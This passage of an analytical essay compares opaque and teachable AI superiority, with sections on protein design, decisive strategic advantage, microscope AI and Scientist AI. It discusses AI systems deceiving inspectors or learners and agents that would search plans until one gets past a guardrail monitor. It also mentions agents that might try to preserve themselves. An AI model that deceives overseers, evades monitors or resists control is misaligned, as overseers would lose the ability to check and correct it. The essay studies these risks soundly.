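Zittrain suggests requiring companies to deposit copies of widely used data sets and algorithms with academics or in escrow, much as a patent requires an inventor to disclose an invention. Outsiders could then look for errors and explanations. But if a model could help someone cause harm, each additional copy would make theft more likely, so a measure that spreads power may also increase the risk of misuse.

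### Loss of human control

If overseers can't follow a system's reasons, they have to judge it by its results. That works reasonably well for AlphaFold, because a laboratory can measure a protein's shape. It would work badly for a system that recommends an economic policy whose effects take ten years to appear.

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL wrote an editorial in *Science* on how AI is becoming harder to understand. 刘 (2026) summarises it for China's *Science and Technology Daily* in *《科学》杂志刊发社论称：AI对人类的理解已开始超越人类对AI的理解*. Horvitz and West point out that AI systems increasingly design other AI systems in ways that people can't follow. Systems also interact in large groups, where their communication may drift away from human language and reasoning. AI systems also learn so much about people that they may come to understand us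 better than we understand them. Horvitz and West fear that AI output will then increasingly match what people expect instead of what is true, and that people will lose the habit of questioning it.

Much of the editorial's argument about where AI is heading doesn't apply to a program like AlphaFold. AlphaFold receives no information about what the biologist hopes to find, so it can't tailor its answer to suit. Its users may still lose the skill of predicting protein shapes without it. That loss does little harm while experiments can catch AlphaFold's errors. It would be more serious in a field where expert judgment is the main check, especially if, as Zittrain expects, organisations stop employing the people who used to make those judgments.

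The concern about systems that understand people applies more to AI teachers than to opaque predictors, because a deceptive conversational tutor could use what it knows about a learner to mislead them. Kim and colleagues support conversational teaching but warn that it is less suitable for potentially deceptive models in high-stakes situations. Chess puzzles taken from AlphaZero don't carry this risk, since AlphaZero has no model of the player who studies them.

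*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, describes "STEM AI", a system designed to know nothing about people. It would train only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and researchers would check that it was not reasoning about anything else. Without a model of human behaviour, it would be much less able to trick anyone, but it would probably also be a poor tutor. Some of the limits that make a system safer could therefore make its superior abilities harder to teach.

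| Danger | Opaque lead | Teachable lead | Which seems worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Experts defer to the system and miss its unusual failures | People misapply ideas they have half learned | Opaque |
| Misuse | The owner can restrict access unless the model leaks | Nobody can recall an idea | Teachable, if developers guard their models well |
| Concentration of power | Users stay dependent on the owner | Users and competitors can learn the idea | Opaque, though competitors may build their own model |
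| Loss of human control | Overseers can check only results | Overseers can check reasons, but a conversational teacher might mislead them | Opaque |

Opaque superiority is worse than teachable superiority on three of the four dangers, but the dangers don't matter equally for every system. If a model's answers are easy to check and its advantage over humans would be very dangerous in the wrong hands, the fourth danger, misuse, could outweigh the other three.

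### How a predictor becomes a source of power

A predictive model can give its owner new abilities without explaining anything, as long as a search procedure proposes candidates for the model to rank.

Protein design works this way. AlphaFold predicts a shape from a sequence, whereas a designer starts with a shape and wants a sequence that will fold into it. A chain of 100 residues has 20^100 possible sequences, or about 10^130, which is too many to try. A simple search starts with a random sequence and changes one residue. The predictor estimates the new shape, and the search keeps the change if the shape is closer to the target. After thousands of rounds, the result may be a protein that no organism has ever made. The designer can use it without learning a rule that connects sequences to shapes. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry recognised design as well as prediction (Manyika 2026, *Introductory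 Notes*), and David Baker shared it with Hassabis and Jumper.

Even an imperfect predictor can save a great deal of work. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 does what the designer wants. The predictor approves 80% of the good candidates, but also 1% of the bad ones. The share of approved candidates that work is

*(0.0001 × 0.8) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.8 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.008*

or about 1 in 126. The laboratory can now expect one success for every 126 candidates it tests, instead of one for every 10,000.

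But a search also tends to find the predictor's mistakes, because a candidate can rank highly either by being good or by being overrated. Suppose that candidates' true quality and the predictor's errors both follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the score is the sum of the two. These are the averages for the top-scoring candidate:

| Candidates searched | Predicted quality | True quality | Overestimate |
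|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The longer search finds a better candidate but overrates it by more. Real predictors may do worse, because their errors can be much larger on candidates unlike anything in their training data. The students who made the guacamole cat were searching for such errors. Designers therefore still have to make and test their proteins.

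AlphaZero combines prediction with search. Better predictions lead almost directly to more wins because the rules of chess determine exactly what position each move produces. Outside games, nobody has a complete set of rules to search with.

### Whether it could give a decisive strategic advantage

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* raises the possibility that STEM AI could give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to prevail over all rivals combined. By solving problems such as protein folding or developing nanotechnology, STEM AI might bring greater economic benefits than any other form of advanced AI, and the holder could invest heavily in making later AI systems safe. Hubinger also warns that the new technology might make powerful AI much easier to build without making it any safer, and that STEM AI couldn't help with the safety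 research because it would know nothing about people.

AlphaFold 2's record suggests that a large lead in one kind of prediction is not enough. DeepMind's lead in 2020 brought it little direct revenue, partly because the company gave the system away. A company that had kept the system to itself would still have had to choose useful targets, make molecules, test them and manufacture the ones that worked.

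A standard formula from computing shows how much those other steps matter. If prediction takes up a fraction *f* of a project's time, and AI makes it *s* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

*1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)*

Suppose prediction takes two years of a ten-year project, so *f* is 0.2. Even if prediction became instantaneous, the project would still take eight years, which is only 1.25 times as fast.

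Better predictions can also prevent failures, which may be worth more than speed. If a predictor halved the 85% failure rate of drugs in clinical trials, the success rate would nearly quadruple, from 15% to 57.5%. But it would have to predict a drug's effects in patients, a much broader task than predicting a protein's shape.

A decisive advantage becomes more plausible as a system accurately predicts more kinds of things. A system that could predict the results of experiments, the output of a redesigned factory and the reactions of rival governments would loosen all of these limits. If a search procedure proposed plans for it to rank, it would be doing the planning itself. Its owner would still need time to build things, and experiments wherever the system's predictions were unreliable. Rivals could also look for situations in which it failed.

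Opacity could help a system keep a broad lead it already had, because rivals who watched it succeed would learn little about how to match it. Opacity alone would not turn a narrow lead into a decisive one.

### Microscope AI

Some researchers hope to benefit from a powerful model's knowledge without letting the model act. In 2019 Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, favoured exploring an approach that his colleague Nick Cammarata had named "microscope AI". Researchers would train a predictive model, look inside it to find out what it had learned, and use that knowledge to make their own decisions. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, posting as evhub, 2019) illustrates the idea with Google Translate. A microscope user would want the knowledge of language contained in the network rather than the translations most people want.

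The proposal assumes that extraction works even for very capable models. Olah thought that, with enough effort, researchers could turn a neural network into code that people can read, though it might be as long as the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines. Gabriel Goh, a member of Olah's team, suggested that the readable version should be able to replace the original with no loss of accuracy. Even if it could, no one person would understand all of the code, but a large community might, with each member learning a part.

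Olah also expected networks' concepts to get clearer as the networks improved, but only up to about human level. Beyond that, the concepts would remain crisp but become increasingly "alien". This is a serious problem for microscope AI, because people could learn the most from superhuman models. Olah hoped that people could still understand AlphaGo's ideas with enough effort, but admitted that this was speculation. Olah had, however, learned a lot from vision networks about how to tell dog breeds apart.

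Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post about a year later, was intrigued but less convinced. Go players had changed their opinions about many corner sequences by studying strong programs' moves and estimates of who was winning. But as far as Filan knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go by looking inside a program. Later work is more encouraging. Researchers have extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero and found a link between DNA fragment lengths and Alzheimer's, though neither result is secure yet.

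Microscope AI depends on a second assumption, that a network can model the world without pursuing goals in it. Hubinger proposes inspecting the network for signs of optimisation, meaning a search for whatever best achieves some goal, and stopping if any appear. But Hubinger doubts that modelling and optimisation are always separable, because a model that can answer "what is the best action for this agent?" probably has to do some kind of search. The inspection would also have to detect optimisation before the network became able to deceive its inspectors.

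Even if both assumptions hold, people who use microscope AI have to compete with people who let AI systems act. Hubinger thinks microscope AI could be good enough for a small number of important decisions, such as a chief executive's, but not for controlling a robot or making millions of minor choices. According to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Olah agreed that microscope AI would probably not be competitive. A group with a large lead and excellent interpretability tools might manage with it for a while, perhaps long enough to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

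Using microscope AI would also mean losing whatever people can't learn. In the earlier example of a 20-point qualitative lead, teaching closed 5 points, so decision-makers who relied on their own understanding would lose the other 15. People would be better able to spot errors and less dependent on the model, but they would also learn dangerous knowledge. An owner can restrict access to that knowledge while it is in the model, but nobody can take it back once people have learned it.

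### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues also want to avoid building agents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they argue that current training methods could produce agents that deceive people or try to preserve themselves. They propose a non-agentic system called Scientist AI, in which one part generates theories to explain data and another uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts are meant to report their uncertainty. The system could help human researchers or act as a guardrail that checks what AI agents do.

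Scientist AI needs less extraction than microscope AI because it is supposed to produce theories itself. But researchers can learn from those theories only if they are short and clear enough to understand. That may be possible for planetary orbits. If protein folding depends on thousands of small effects, the most accurate theory might be as hard to read as AlphaFold's weights. Researchers would then have to choose between a theory they could learn and a more accurate one they would have to trust without understanding.

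The guardrail doesn't require anyone to learn anything. Scientist AI could estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and a simple program could block the action if the estimate exceeded a fixed limit. This would use the system's superior predictions even where they are opaque, but people would be relying on estimates whose reasons they might not be able to check. An agent that tried many plans until one got through would also tend to find the guardrail's mistakes, just as a protein search finds sequences that the predictor scores too highly.

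A system designed without goals can still become harmful. Someone could connect it to a program that proposes actions, uses the system's predictions to choose the one most likely to achieve a given goal, and carries out that action. The combination would be an agent, so the safety of Scientist AI depends partly on who can use it and what they are allowed to connect to it.
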